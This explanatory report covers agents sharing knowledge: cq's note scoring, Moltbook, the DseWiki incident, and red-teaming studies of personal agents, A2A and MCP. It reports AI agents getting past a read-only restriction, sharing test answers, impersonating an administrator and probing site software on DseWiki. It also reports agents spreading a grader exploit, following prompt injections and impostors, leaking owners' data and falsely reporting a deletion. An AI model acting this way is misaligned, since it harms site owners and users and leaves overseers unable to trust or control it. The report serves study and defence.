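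An attacker's agents confirm a note whether it is right or wrong, so their confirmations shouldn't change a reader's opinion of it. cq currently adds 0.1 to a note's score for each confirmation, regardless of who sends it. Five confirmations would raise a new note from 0.5 to 1.0, whether they came from five companies, five copies of one model or five accounts belonging to the note's author.

Copies of a model can behave very similarly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the shared code the same name. In another, agents could build anything they liked and talk to each other, but more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program and then ran into similar problems. Anthropic expects more variety in practice, where agents have different instructions and histories and run on different models. However, using different models adds only limited variety,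 since language models from different companies often make the same errors.

Early notes also have an advantage, as they do on X. Agents mostly see the notes at the top of the results, so those notes collect more confirmations and stay there.

### Review, reputation and diversity

cq's design tries to deal with copies by looking at where confirmations come from. Three agents from three independent organisations count for more than 800 agents from two. An agent that finds a note can also see which families of models confirmed it. This is a clear improvement on counting agents, and it makes an attack more expensive, because the attacker has to pass as several organisations. How much more expensive depends on how carefully cq verifies them. If registering an organisation takes only an email address, the rule provides almost no protection.

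Diversity rules also hold back good notes on obscure subjects. If only one company uses an old accounting program, no other organisation can confirm the company's notes about it, however accurate they are. cq could show such a note with a warning instead of hiding it, and let the agent test it before relying on it.

Human reviewers can reject advertisements, leaked passwords and instructions unrelated to the problem. They are much less able to tell whether a technical claim is true. Wilson admits that reviewers judge whether a note looks correct, general and safe, but can't reproduce the conditions in which the agent made its discovery. He considers this acceptable because Stack Overflow and Wikipedia work the same way. But the author of a Stack Overflow answer could reply to objections, and agents can write notes faster than people can check them.

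Reviewing a million notes a year at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of about 19 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. If reviewers spent half an hour reproducing each result, they would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 people. Reviewers will be under pressure to approve notes quickly, and Mozilla.ai warns that developers already tend to trust automated suggestions too readily and may approve notes without reading them when a deadline is near.

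Reviewers' time would be better spent asking for notes that come with a test. For the GitHub example, the test could send a deliberately faulty request and check the status code. Another agent could run it in seconds, and the result would come from GitHub rather than from another agent's opinion. If GitHub later changed its interface, the test would show that the note was out of date. Agents would have to run these tests in isolation, since a stranger's test could be harmful. Some advice, such as which of two tools is easier to maintain, has no quick test. cq's notes don't currently include a test, or even the evidence that led the agent to its conclusion.

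Reputation helps reviewers decide where to look first. Wilson would let contributors earn it when others confirm their notes, and would take privileges away from reviewers who approve notes that later turn out to be bad. A patient attacker can easily earn a good reputation by having an agent submit a hundred correct but trivial notes before a harmful one. An honest agent's record can also mislead reviewers if its operator changes the program, as TomWikiAssist's operator apparently did. For these reasons, *Architecture* holds the organisation that runs an agent responsible, and requires the same review for every note, whoever proposed it.

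Agents might also learn which sources to distrust. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without telling it that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the lying source from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Mythos 5's route decisions stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Agents can detect unreliable sources this way in a knowledge base only if it has several independent notes on the same subject. cq tries to avoid duplicates, which leaves agents with fewer notes to compare.

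### Training new models on agents' notes

Public notes may also end up in the training data of future models, as Stack Overflow's answers did. Many people worry that models trained on text from earlier models will get worse with each generation, an effect called model collapse. Errors can build up, and information can disappear even if no model makes an error.

Suppose one note in a hundred describes a rare fault. A model learns from these notes and writes a hundred new ones, each with a 1 per cent chance of mentioning the fault. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of the new notes mentions it. If none does, and the next model learns only from the new notes, that model cannot learn about the fault. If this process repeats for long enough, the fault disappears from the notes in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case the notes describe only that fault.

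One reply is that developers can keep the old text. If they add each new set of notes to the original hundred instead of replacing the originals, the rare fault always stays in the training data. This works for anything that people wrote about before AI systems took over from them, but not for software that came out after programmers stopped posting on Stack Overflow, because there is no large human-written archive to keep.

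An agent's notes on new software can contain information that no earlier model had. An agent that discovers how GitHub reports errors, for example, has learned this from GitHub itself. Training on that note is more like training on a laboratory record than on a model's imitation of its own training data. This benefit depends on the agent running the experiment and reporting it correctly, which is another reason to attach tests. AI developers also need to know which notes are based on observation, but cq's provenance records show only who proposed and approved each note.

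Developers can also train only on notes that many agents have confirmed. This removes some errors, but it favours common problems over rare ones. Under cq's planned rules, confidence in a correct note about a fault that appears once a year would start to fall after 90 days without a confirmation, well before the next agent needed it. Wilson lists a related risk, that agents will all settle on the same practices and stop exploring alternatives. cq could keep more rare knowledge by lowering confidence in a note when agents try the advice and it fails, rather than just because nobody has needed it recently.

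## Message boards used by AI agents: Moltbook and DseWiki

Agents can post to one another on a message board without anyone's approval, whereas in cq's team stores a person approves each note before other agents can find it. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum built for agents. DseWiki is a little-used German wiki for programmers that agents turned into a message board in May and June 2026 without asking its owner. They used it to swap answers to test questions, whereas most comments on Moltbook got no reply.

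### Moltbook's growth and its exposed database

Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, launched Moltbook on 28 January. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes a Reddit-style site where members post in topic-based groups and vote on one another's posts. Only agents were supposed to take part, but people could watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that TomWikiAssist used. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and by 31 January they were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day in over 2,200 groups.

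Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. It held private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys, the secret codes that agents use to log in. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. An intruder could also have rewritten popular posts to include a prompt injection, which thousands of agents might then have read. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it.

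The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook let anyone register agents in bulk. It also did not check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person, so people could write posts themselves and submit them with a simple program.

Such a check is hard to design. Many websites keep software out with puzzles that are easier for people. Moltbook would need the reverse, a puzzle that software can solve in a second and a person can't. But a person could have a program solve the puzzle and then post their own text, so passing would show only that the account has access to software.

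Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook in March, less than two months after it opened.

### Which posts came from people

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion, claimed to be conscious or declared their hostility to people. Researchers used the timing of posts to find out whether agents had come up with these ideas by themselves. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals to see whether it has anything to do. An agent left alone therefore posts in a steady rhythm, and an owner who tells it to post something breaks the rhythm. The researchers measured this with the coefficient of variation:

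$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap between an account's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose one account has gaps of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 hours, and another has gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 6.0 and 9.5 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first has a coefficient of 0.02 and the second 0.99. The first account looks like it posts on a timer, while the second looks like a person who posts several times in one sitting and then leaves for hours.

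None of the six best-known episodes began with an account that was clearly autonomous by this measure. A 44-hour shutdown provided a separate check, because Moltbook reset the agents' keys and owners had to reconnect them. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of the first to return, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention.

The method can be wrong in both directions. If an owner tells an agent once to behave like a prophet and then leaves it alone, the agent's posts will be regularly timed even though the idea came from a person. An agent that answers messages as they arrive will post irregularly without any human help. The result is good evidence that people were involved in the famous posts, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all posts that agents made on their own.

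People seem to have had less control over what happened after a post. Their measurable influence on a conversation halved every 0.65 levels of reply, so about 34 per cent remained after one reply and 12 per cent after two.

Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments on Moltbook, posting them about 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. Averages over all the site's comments may therefore partly reflect that operator's program.

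### How far Moltbook's agents responded to one another

In Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of other messages. Longer exchanges soon drifted off topic. When researchers used software to label the emotion in each text, they found that posts expressing fear drew joyful replies a third of the time. Some of these replies may have been meant to encourage, which such software can easily label as joy.

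A few accounts on Moltbook received most of the upvotes. This happens on human forums too, but on Moltbook a high score might come from one person voting from many accounts.

In a sample of about 39,000 posts, 18.4 per cent contained language urging an action. Researchers found these posts with a list of words and phrases, a method that does not distinguish dangerous commands from advice to back up one's files. The figure also doesn't measure how many agents followed the instructions. These posts were more likely than others to draw replies warning that something was unsafe, but the warnings could protect only agents that read them before acting.

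### What the agents did on DseWiki

Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, discovered the DseWiki activity in late August 2026. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and the group had been searching the internet for agents doing things they shouldn't. They counted around 18,000 messages under more than 3,700 names on a handful of public wikis, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reports that more than 15,000 of the edits were on DseWiki.

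The researchers believe the agents were doing a test of web research. In a passage of their report quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472*, they say the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The agents got round this restriction. Most of the dates below come from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), and SiliconANGLE is the source for the visits on 21 June.

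| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices and removes them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network browse the wiki |
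| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |

The test's design made sharing valuable. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a German news agency report, explains that the agents had to look up information in several rounds and had much less time after the first round. Some also received questions that others had already answered. The agents posted answers and links, asked one another for help and tried to predict the next questions. They also exchanged ways to get round their restrictions. Some pages helped them work out when their sessions were about to end.

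Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent working alone has a 10 per cent chance of finding an answer before time runs out. If 30 agents try the same question independently and post what they find, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9³⁰). The next agent to get that question can then copy the answer in seconds. A group can therefore do very well on a test that almost all its members would fail alone.

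An agent can quickly check an answer that comes with a link, because opening a page takes much less time than finding it. An answer without a link is harder to check, and the short time limit gives an agent a reason to copy it anyway. One wrong answer could then spread to everyone who reads it, and the agents that repeat it would add no independent evidence. Agents can't check predictions of coming questions until the questions arrive.

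It is less obvious why agents posted answers after finishing their own questions, instead of free riding. They may have expected to need other agents' answers in a later round. Another possible reason is that copies of a model tend to act alike, so if one is inclined to post, most are. Neither explanation requires the agents to have agreed on a plan.

### What the moderator faced

DseWiki is about 25 years old and had been largely dormant. Anyone could edit it, which is practical when a few programmers visit and a moderator occasionally removes an advertisement. In the busiest week, the agents made about 1,900 edits a day, more than one a minute. Finding and undoing that week's edits at ten seconds each would have taken 36 hours of continuous work. According to the German news agency report, the agents wrote new posts faster than the administrator could delete the old ones.

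The agents also adapted to the deletions. One noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and told the others to use a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". Some agents posed as an administrator by using an account with a nearly identical name. The wiki relied on people recognising familiar names and on vandals eventually getting bored, and neither defence worked against the agents.

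Agents also looked for weaknesses in the wiki's software. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed his description. Besides cluttering some unused pages, the agents' activity harmed the programmers the wiki was made for, who no longer have an open wiki. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* reports that since early September anyone who wants to edit DseWiki has needed a password.

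### What OpenAI has confirmed

The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their instructions or private reasoning. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) says the researchers had to make educated guesses, including about whose agents these were. About half the names referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs and the visits by OpenAI employees were better evidence. The logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI runs some of its work.

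Reuters published the story on Friday 4 September, the same day as the researchers' report and 74 days after the main activity stopped. OpenAI first said it couldn't comment on a report it had not seen. On Saturday it acknowledged in a post on X that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the statement in full.

| | Researchers' findings | OpenAI's position |
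|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | Probably OpenAI | Confirmed |
| What the agents were doing | Sharing answers to a timed test of web research | Called it misalignment, without describing the test |
| Which sites they used | DseWiki and a handful of other wikis, with more found later | "Several internet sites", which it did not name |
| How it ended | OpenAI probably intervened | Did not say what it did or when it learned of the activity |

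Misalignment here means that an AI system does something its developer did not intend. OpenAI argued that it had treated such behaviour as a research question to describe in publications, and that the wiki incident resembled examples it had already shared. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident.

This reasonably explains why the case didn't fit an existing procedure, but it is a weaker reason for staying silent. A wiki's owner cannot learn from a general example in a research document who filled the site with test answers, or whether the agents will return. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the July breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by a separate group of OpenAI agents. Four people also said that others inside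 the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to officials rather than the public, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of the law's categories.

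On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six incident reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* lists them. DseWiki is not among them, although one report describes models using a software repository as a message board. Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify other organisations, have no fixed deadline. The wiki incident would probably have counted as complex, so the new rules might not have made it public any sooner.

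Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should extend existing transparency laws to cover such events. A legal duty to disclose would help most with incidents that outsiders can't see. DseWiki's edits were public, but people outside OpenAI still took more than two months to work out what they were.

### Why the agents on DseWiki pooled results

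A natural explanation for the difference is that DseWiki's agents shared a task, while Moltbook's didn't. If two agents have the same question, one can use the other's answer directly. But an agent that manages one person's calendar has little to learn from another agent's thoughts about memory, and may have nothing to add beyond a polite reply.

Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents gives this explanation some support. Clark writes that the agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on the same 71 mathematical problems. They had a public board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every proof the automatic grader accepted. In the first 57 minutes they correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to trick the grader. The trick spread through the library and messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the grader to accept proofs for the other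 34.

Agents with a common task learned from one another very quickly, but they picked up a cheat as readily as a real proof. Nine of the 100 agents used the cheat without hesitation, and five more gave in after seeing cheaters succeed. Another 62 never noticed it. The remaining 24 refused to use it and warned others, filed bug reports and proposed fixes, and one of them announced a boycott. But they could not remove a false proof from the library, and nobody read the complaints channel during the experiment.

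A common task is not enough, however. Anthropic's game-building agents also had one, and they did far worse than its agents that searched for security flaws. Pieces of a game have to fit together, but a flaw or the answer to a factual question is useful to others without further work. The explanation should therefore be the narrower one that agents pool results well when the results are useful as they are.

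The number of replies is also a poor way to compare how much agents pool knowledge on the two boards, because an agent that copies an answer from a wiki has no reason to reply. DseWiki might score as low as Moltbook by that measure. A better measure would be how much more often agents got questions right after reading the board. OpenAI could calculate this for DseWiki from its own records, but on Moltbook it would be hard to define a right answer.

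Several rival explanations could also account for the difference.

- **The agents may have been much more alike.** DseWiki's agents came from one company and may have been copies of one model, while Moltbook's had thousands of owners. Copies given the same problem may independently choose the same meeting place. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, like two friends who lose each other in a station and both go to the main clock.
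- **Training may have taught them the habit.** Willison suggests that if the agents were still in training, the process may have rewarded those that used the wiki, so later agents would have started out knowing where to look. He stresses that OpenAI has not confirmed this.
- **They had something to gain.** Agents on DseWiki had a deadline and a test to pass. Moltbook's agents mostly posted because their software woke them up and told them to take part.
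- **Moltbook's data include many people.** Owners who prompted their agents to say something shocking, and operators who flooded the site with comments, would make exchanges look shallow even if the autonomous agents were good at working together.
- **People may have found only the successes.** Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, and that most of these finds are only a handful of posts. Some may be failed attempts to start a board like the one on DseWiki.

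Anthropic's game builders are evidence against similarity between agents as a complete explanation, since each of those groups also consisted of similar agents. But similarity may still explain how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Researchers could separate the causes by giving agents a forum and varying one thing at a time, such as whether they have the same questions, run on the same model or have a deadline. The narrower version of the common-task explanation fits the current evidence best, but without such experiments nobody can say how much of the difference it accounts for.

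### Identity, consent and responsibility

On both boards, a name was very weak evidence of who was posting. One person could control dozens of Moltbook accounts. The 3,700 names on DseWiki can't be taken as a count of agents, because an agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

The researchers instead identified the agents on DseWiki by their behaviour, noticing their speed and their intense focus on technical questions of the kind AI companies use in tests. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. These methods work on agents that make no effort to look human, and they can show that an agent wrote something without showing who operates the agent. Axios reports that nobody has traced most of the newly found sites to a company. A credential that linked an agent to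 its operator would make this possible, if agents could not post without one.

Moltbook invited agents and their owners signed up, so the consent problem was mostly one of security. Owners had agreed to let their agents talk in public, but not to have their email addresses and private messages published. DseWiki's owner had never agreed to host agents. Open editing on a wiki is meant for people to improve its pages, and the moderator's deletions showed that the agents were unwelcome.

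Other sites had even less to do with OpenAI's tests. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and tens of thousands of visits to a single news page at Vanderbilt University. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the foundation discovered this itself and that OpenAI had not reported it.

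Responsibility for a harmful post on Moltbook is hard to assign because it could lie with the agent's owner, someone who had stolen the agent's key, the people who made its software, or the site that left the keys unprotected. Responsibility is much easier to assign on DseWiki because one company ran the agents, chose their task and could stop them, so it did not depend on which of the 3,700 names had made a post.

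DeepMind's researchers recommend giving groups of agents an official place to communicate, where people and other agents can inspect what they write. Agents would then have less reason to take over someone else's website, and the operator would know where to look. But the posts on DseWiki were already public and in ordinary language, and the agents used it for four weeks before the activity stopped. An official board would make monitoring easier, but the operator would still have to read it and be willing to shut the agents down.

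## Personal agents that hold their owners' private data

In 2026, 22 technology founders and investors had dinner at a restaurant in New York while 14 of their AI agents met in an online chatroom. Dorothy Chang, the venture capital investor who organised the dinner, limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and told the agents to share only what their owners had permitted. Her own agent asked the others to introduce themselves, request a favour and offer one. According to The Indian Express, some offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful, while others misunderstood and asked a question instead of requesting a favour. One guest said the agents "didn't achieve anything", though he enjoyed watching them try.

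A personal agent is useful because it can read its owner's email, calendar and files, but it could also repeat anything it finds there. The agents on DseWiki probably all worked for one company, whereas those at the dinner had different principals, whose interests could easily conflict.

Chang's permission rule is harder to follow than it looks, because permission depends on who receives the information and why. A founder might want their agent to tell an investor, but not a rival founder, how many months of money the company has left. Researchers call this contextual privacy. To respect it, an agent has to know who it is dealing with, what its owner would want, and what the recipient could work out by combining the answer with other facts.

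### What agents gave away

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, files and a memory that persisted between conversations. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The failures they collected show that weaknesses exist, but the study did not estimate how often agents fail. An ordinary owner therefore can't use it to judge how likely a leak is.

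Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They posted on a forum, sent private messages and traded goods, and had interacted for weeks before the tests.

In the first study, an agent called Jarvis managed a fictional owner's mailbox. Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number contained in one of the emails. When the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it unredacted, including the number, a bank account and medical details. Another agent, Ash, gave someone a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine. A third agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's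 private email address. The agents were much better at refusing requests for a specific secret than requests for a document that contained one.

On Microsoft's platform, agents also relayed private information without their owners' knowledge. An attacker gave one agent the made-up job of helping another agent settle in. The helper wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the other agent revealed its owner's disability accommodation, pharmacy, medical schedule and emergency contact. The helper passed all this to the attacker, whose name never appeared in the conversation between the two agents.

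In another test, a single message asked an agent to disclose private data about its owner's wallet and to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group did both. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes without further action by the attacker, and stopped only when the agents reached limits on how much they could do. The agents made more than 100 calls to language models, at their owners' expense. Each agent passed the message to one other agent. If each had passed it to two, the sixth round alone could have reached 64 agents.

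Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can pass a message on. This limit would have stopped the wallet message early, because the agents forwarded the same instructions. It would be harder to apply to the helper, which wrote new questions in its own words, because the platform would have to detect that those questions resulted from the attacker's message.

### Whose instructions agents followed

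The agents in *Agents of Chaos* each had an owner, but they carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, whoever made them. One researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash by copying the owner's display name on the chat server. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with this researcher, it compared the account numbers and refused to comply. In a new private conversation, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. Writing the owner's account number into Ash's permanent instructions would help on that server, but an agent that also uses email and other services needs a reliable way to recognise its owner on each of them.

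Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. Later edits acted as a prompt injection that persisted across sessions. Ash removed people from the chat server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent one of those agents a link to the rules without being asked.

An agent could also harm its owner by following the wishes of a stranger who impersonated no one. To protect a secret that a researcher had emailed to it, the agent Ash erased its own email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

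Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served or what they owed to everyone else, so they tended to satisfy whoever made the most urgent, recent or forceful request. Telling an agent who its owner is doesn't solve this, because the model receives that statement in the same stream of text as an impostor's claim to be the owner.

### False claims and refusals

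After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that an invented person was planning violence and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several people involved in the study were asking about the message.

On Microsoft's platform, an attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accusing agent wrote 108 of them, and other agents made up supporting evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The number of comments therefore reflected the post's visibility and was no evidence that the claim was true.

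Some agents on the platform tried to check what they heard. In a Sybil attack, one person used three accounts to tell agents about a fictitious audit, and each account vouched for the other two. Many agents accepted the vouching as confirmation. One of them listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarised each conversation. Others refused, including one that replied that agreement among accounts was not a credential.

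Agents in both studies also resisted some attacks and warned one another. Those in the first study refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails, or obey text formatted to look like a system command. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira. Mira had already complied, but became more cautious after Doug's warning. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a popular post in favour of privacy, and others later repeated the post's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

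A correct refusal can come from poor reasoning. The agents Doug and Mira rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking one of those accounts, and a real impostor would have given the same reassurance. Their agreement added no evidence because both relied on the same check. They also rejected every other kind of proof the sender offered, so an owner who had really lost access could not have convinced them.

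Better models will probably resist more of these attacks. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace where smaller models were vulnerable, but that even GPT-5 struggled on the network. The two tests used different models and different attacks, so they can't show how much harder the network made it to resist them.

Even a low failure rate can be too high for private data. If an agent answers one in a hundred improper requests, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of leaking something over a hundred such requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An owner therefore needs limits that hold even when the model makes a mistake.

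### How one agent finds and instructs another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents from different companies a common way to work together. For example, a patient's agent could use it to request a test result from her clinic's agent. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026.

1. **Finding the agent.** The clinic publishes an Agent Card, a file that software can read at a standard location on the clinic's website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required contents, which include the agent's name, a description, the address for messages, the formats it accepts and its skills, such as "release a test result".
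2. **Identifying it.** The card can carry a digital signature, which Ana's agent should check. It can also state how a caller must prove its own identity.
3. **Instructing it.** Ana's agent sends a message. The clinic's agent either answers at once or opens a task, whose progress both sides can follow.
4. **Getting the result.** The clinic's agent can send updates while it works. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* explains that a finished task can produce a report or other structured result. Ana's agent can also cancel the task.

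According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can do all this without revealing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. This lets competing companies' agents work together, but it also prevents Ana's agent from looking inside the clinic's agent to see how it handles her data.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A server lists its tools with a description of each, the agent chooses one and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The clinic's agent might use MCP to look up Ana's result and A2A to send it to her agent. The two protocols can overlap. For example, specification.website offers its search function through both. MCP gives attackers another opening, because agents often choose tools by their descriptions. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which false descriptions steered an agent towards a tool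 the attacker controlled.

### What a signed identity proves

The clinic signs its Agent Card by using a secret key to calculate a code from the card's text. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if any character of the text has changed. A successful check proves that somebody with the clinic's secret key signed exactly this card. Ana's agent still has to get the clinic's real public key from a source it trusts, and a thief who stole the secret key could sign cards too. Signing is optional in A2A, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

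A signature doesn't show that an agent is honest, because a false message can carry a valid signature. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents booked meetings for a professor and students. The agents refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false information that their principals had presented as fact. One such falsehood was that the recipient's other appointment had been cancelled. When all the agents used GPT-5.4, the recipient acted on it in every run. With a mixture of models, the recipient did so in 20 to 30 per cent of runs, though the researchers had refined the attack only on GPT-5.4.

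A signature also doesn't show that an agent is competent. Ash could have signed its report that it had deleted the secret, and the report would still have been wrong.

The recipient of a request has to check an agent's authority separately from its identity. A student's agent can prove that it belongs to the student, but this doesn't entitle it to cancel the professor's other appointments. The recipient also needs to know what the student may decide and which of those decisions the student has delegated to the agent.

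### One test result for one patient

Delegation is safer if the permission is narrow and ordinary software enforces it. Before her agent contacts the clinic, Ana logs in to the clinic's website and approves a credential, a signed permission with these terms:

| Term | Limit |
|---|---|
| Who can use it | Ana's agent, identified by its public key |
| What it covers | Reading the result of Ana's cholesterol test of 1 October |
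| When it works | Once, between 14:00 and 14:30 on 7 October |
| Passing on the credential | Forbidden |
| Sharing the result | With Ana only |

Her agent sends the credential with its request and signs the request with its own key. Ordinary software at the clinic checks both signatures, the time, and whether the agent has already used the credential or Ana has withdrawn it. The software then fetches this one result and gives it to the clinic's agent, which never receives the rest of Ana's record and so can't be talked into revealing it.

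If a prompt injection makes Ana's agent ask for her full record, the software refuses the request. It also refuses a request made at 14:31, and one from an insurer's agent that has a copy of the credential, because that agent can't sign with the key that belongs to Ana's agent.

The ban on sharing the result is much weaker, because once Ana's agent has read the number, the clinic's software cannot stop it from passing it to another agent. The clinic could make the agent's provider promise not to allow this, and Ana could install a filter on her agent's outgoing messages, but the credential enforces neither. The agent on Microsoft's platform that revealed its owner's medical schedule already had the information, so a strict credential at the doctor's office would not have prevented this.

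Ana could tell her agent to forget the result after showing it to her, but the agent may still have it. When Ash removed some researchers' names from its memory files, the names remained in its ongoing conversation, and it later acknowledged knowing one of the people.

Several narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one. Chugh and colleagues had students' agents each ask a professor's agent about the professor's availability on a different weekday, so that someone could combine the answers into a schedule for the whole week. Each request looked reasonable on its own. In every run, the professor's agent named the events on the calendar, although "free" or "busy" would have been enough. A good privacy norm would therefore be for agents to give the least detailed answer that serves the request and to keep track of what their answers to related requests have already revealed.

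### The argument for a social harness

A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a way to receive messages. Chugh and colleagues argue that existing harnesses mainly manage how an agent deals with its owner, and that agents also need a "social harness" for dealing with one another.

They also argue that even honest agents often fail to coordinate. In one experiment, a professor's agent tried to arrange a 30-minute meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants, each managing its owner's calendar. The table gives the results with five assistants, over ten runs for each combination of models. In the mixed groups, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest on GPT-5.4.

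| How the agents communicated | Success, all GPT-5.4 | Messages per run | Success, mixed group | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, with separate memories | 30% | 242 | 0% | 126 |
| Separate conversations, with one shared memory per agent | 50% | 237 | 90% | 204 |
| Group chat | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

With separate memories, the professor's agent in the mixed group asked everyone when they were free but couldn't combine the replies. A shared memory fixed most of this, though in a related experiment it also led the professor's agent to send students updates about other people's meetings. Agents in the group chat sent far fewer messages, but they wrote replies at the same time and didn't address what the others had said. Each combination was run only ten times, so the difference between 80 and 90 per cent is a single run.

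The proposed harness has five layers:

1. **Identity.** Agents sign their messages, and recipients can check which principal each agent acts for.
2. **Communication.** Everyone in a group receives messages in the same order, and the harness can settle whose turn it is before a model starts writing.
3. **A personal firewall.** Software checks messages against the principal's policies and the sender's authority, and an isolated model examines free text for manipulation.
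4. **Shared norms.** The participants agree on rules for a task, such as who may speak next, how many must accept a time and when the conversation ends.
5. **Institutions.** Signed records allow someone to investigate misconduct later and withdraw an agent's access.

The norms would deal with a problem that identity checks can't. In another test, one assistant kept making excuses for why its owner couldn't attend a meeting, and the others often postponed it. A rule that four of the five assistants are enough would have let the others go ahead.

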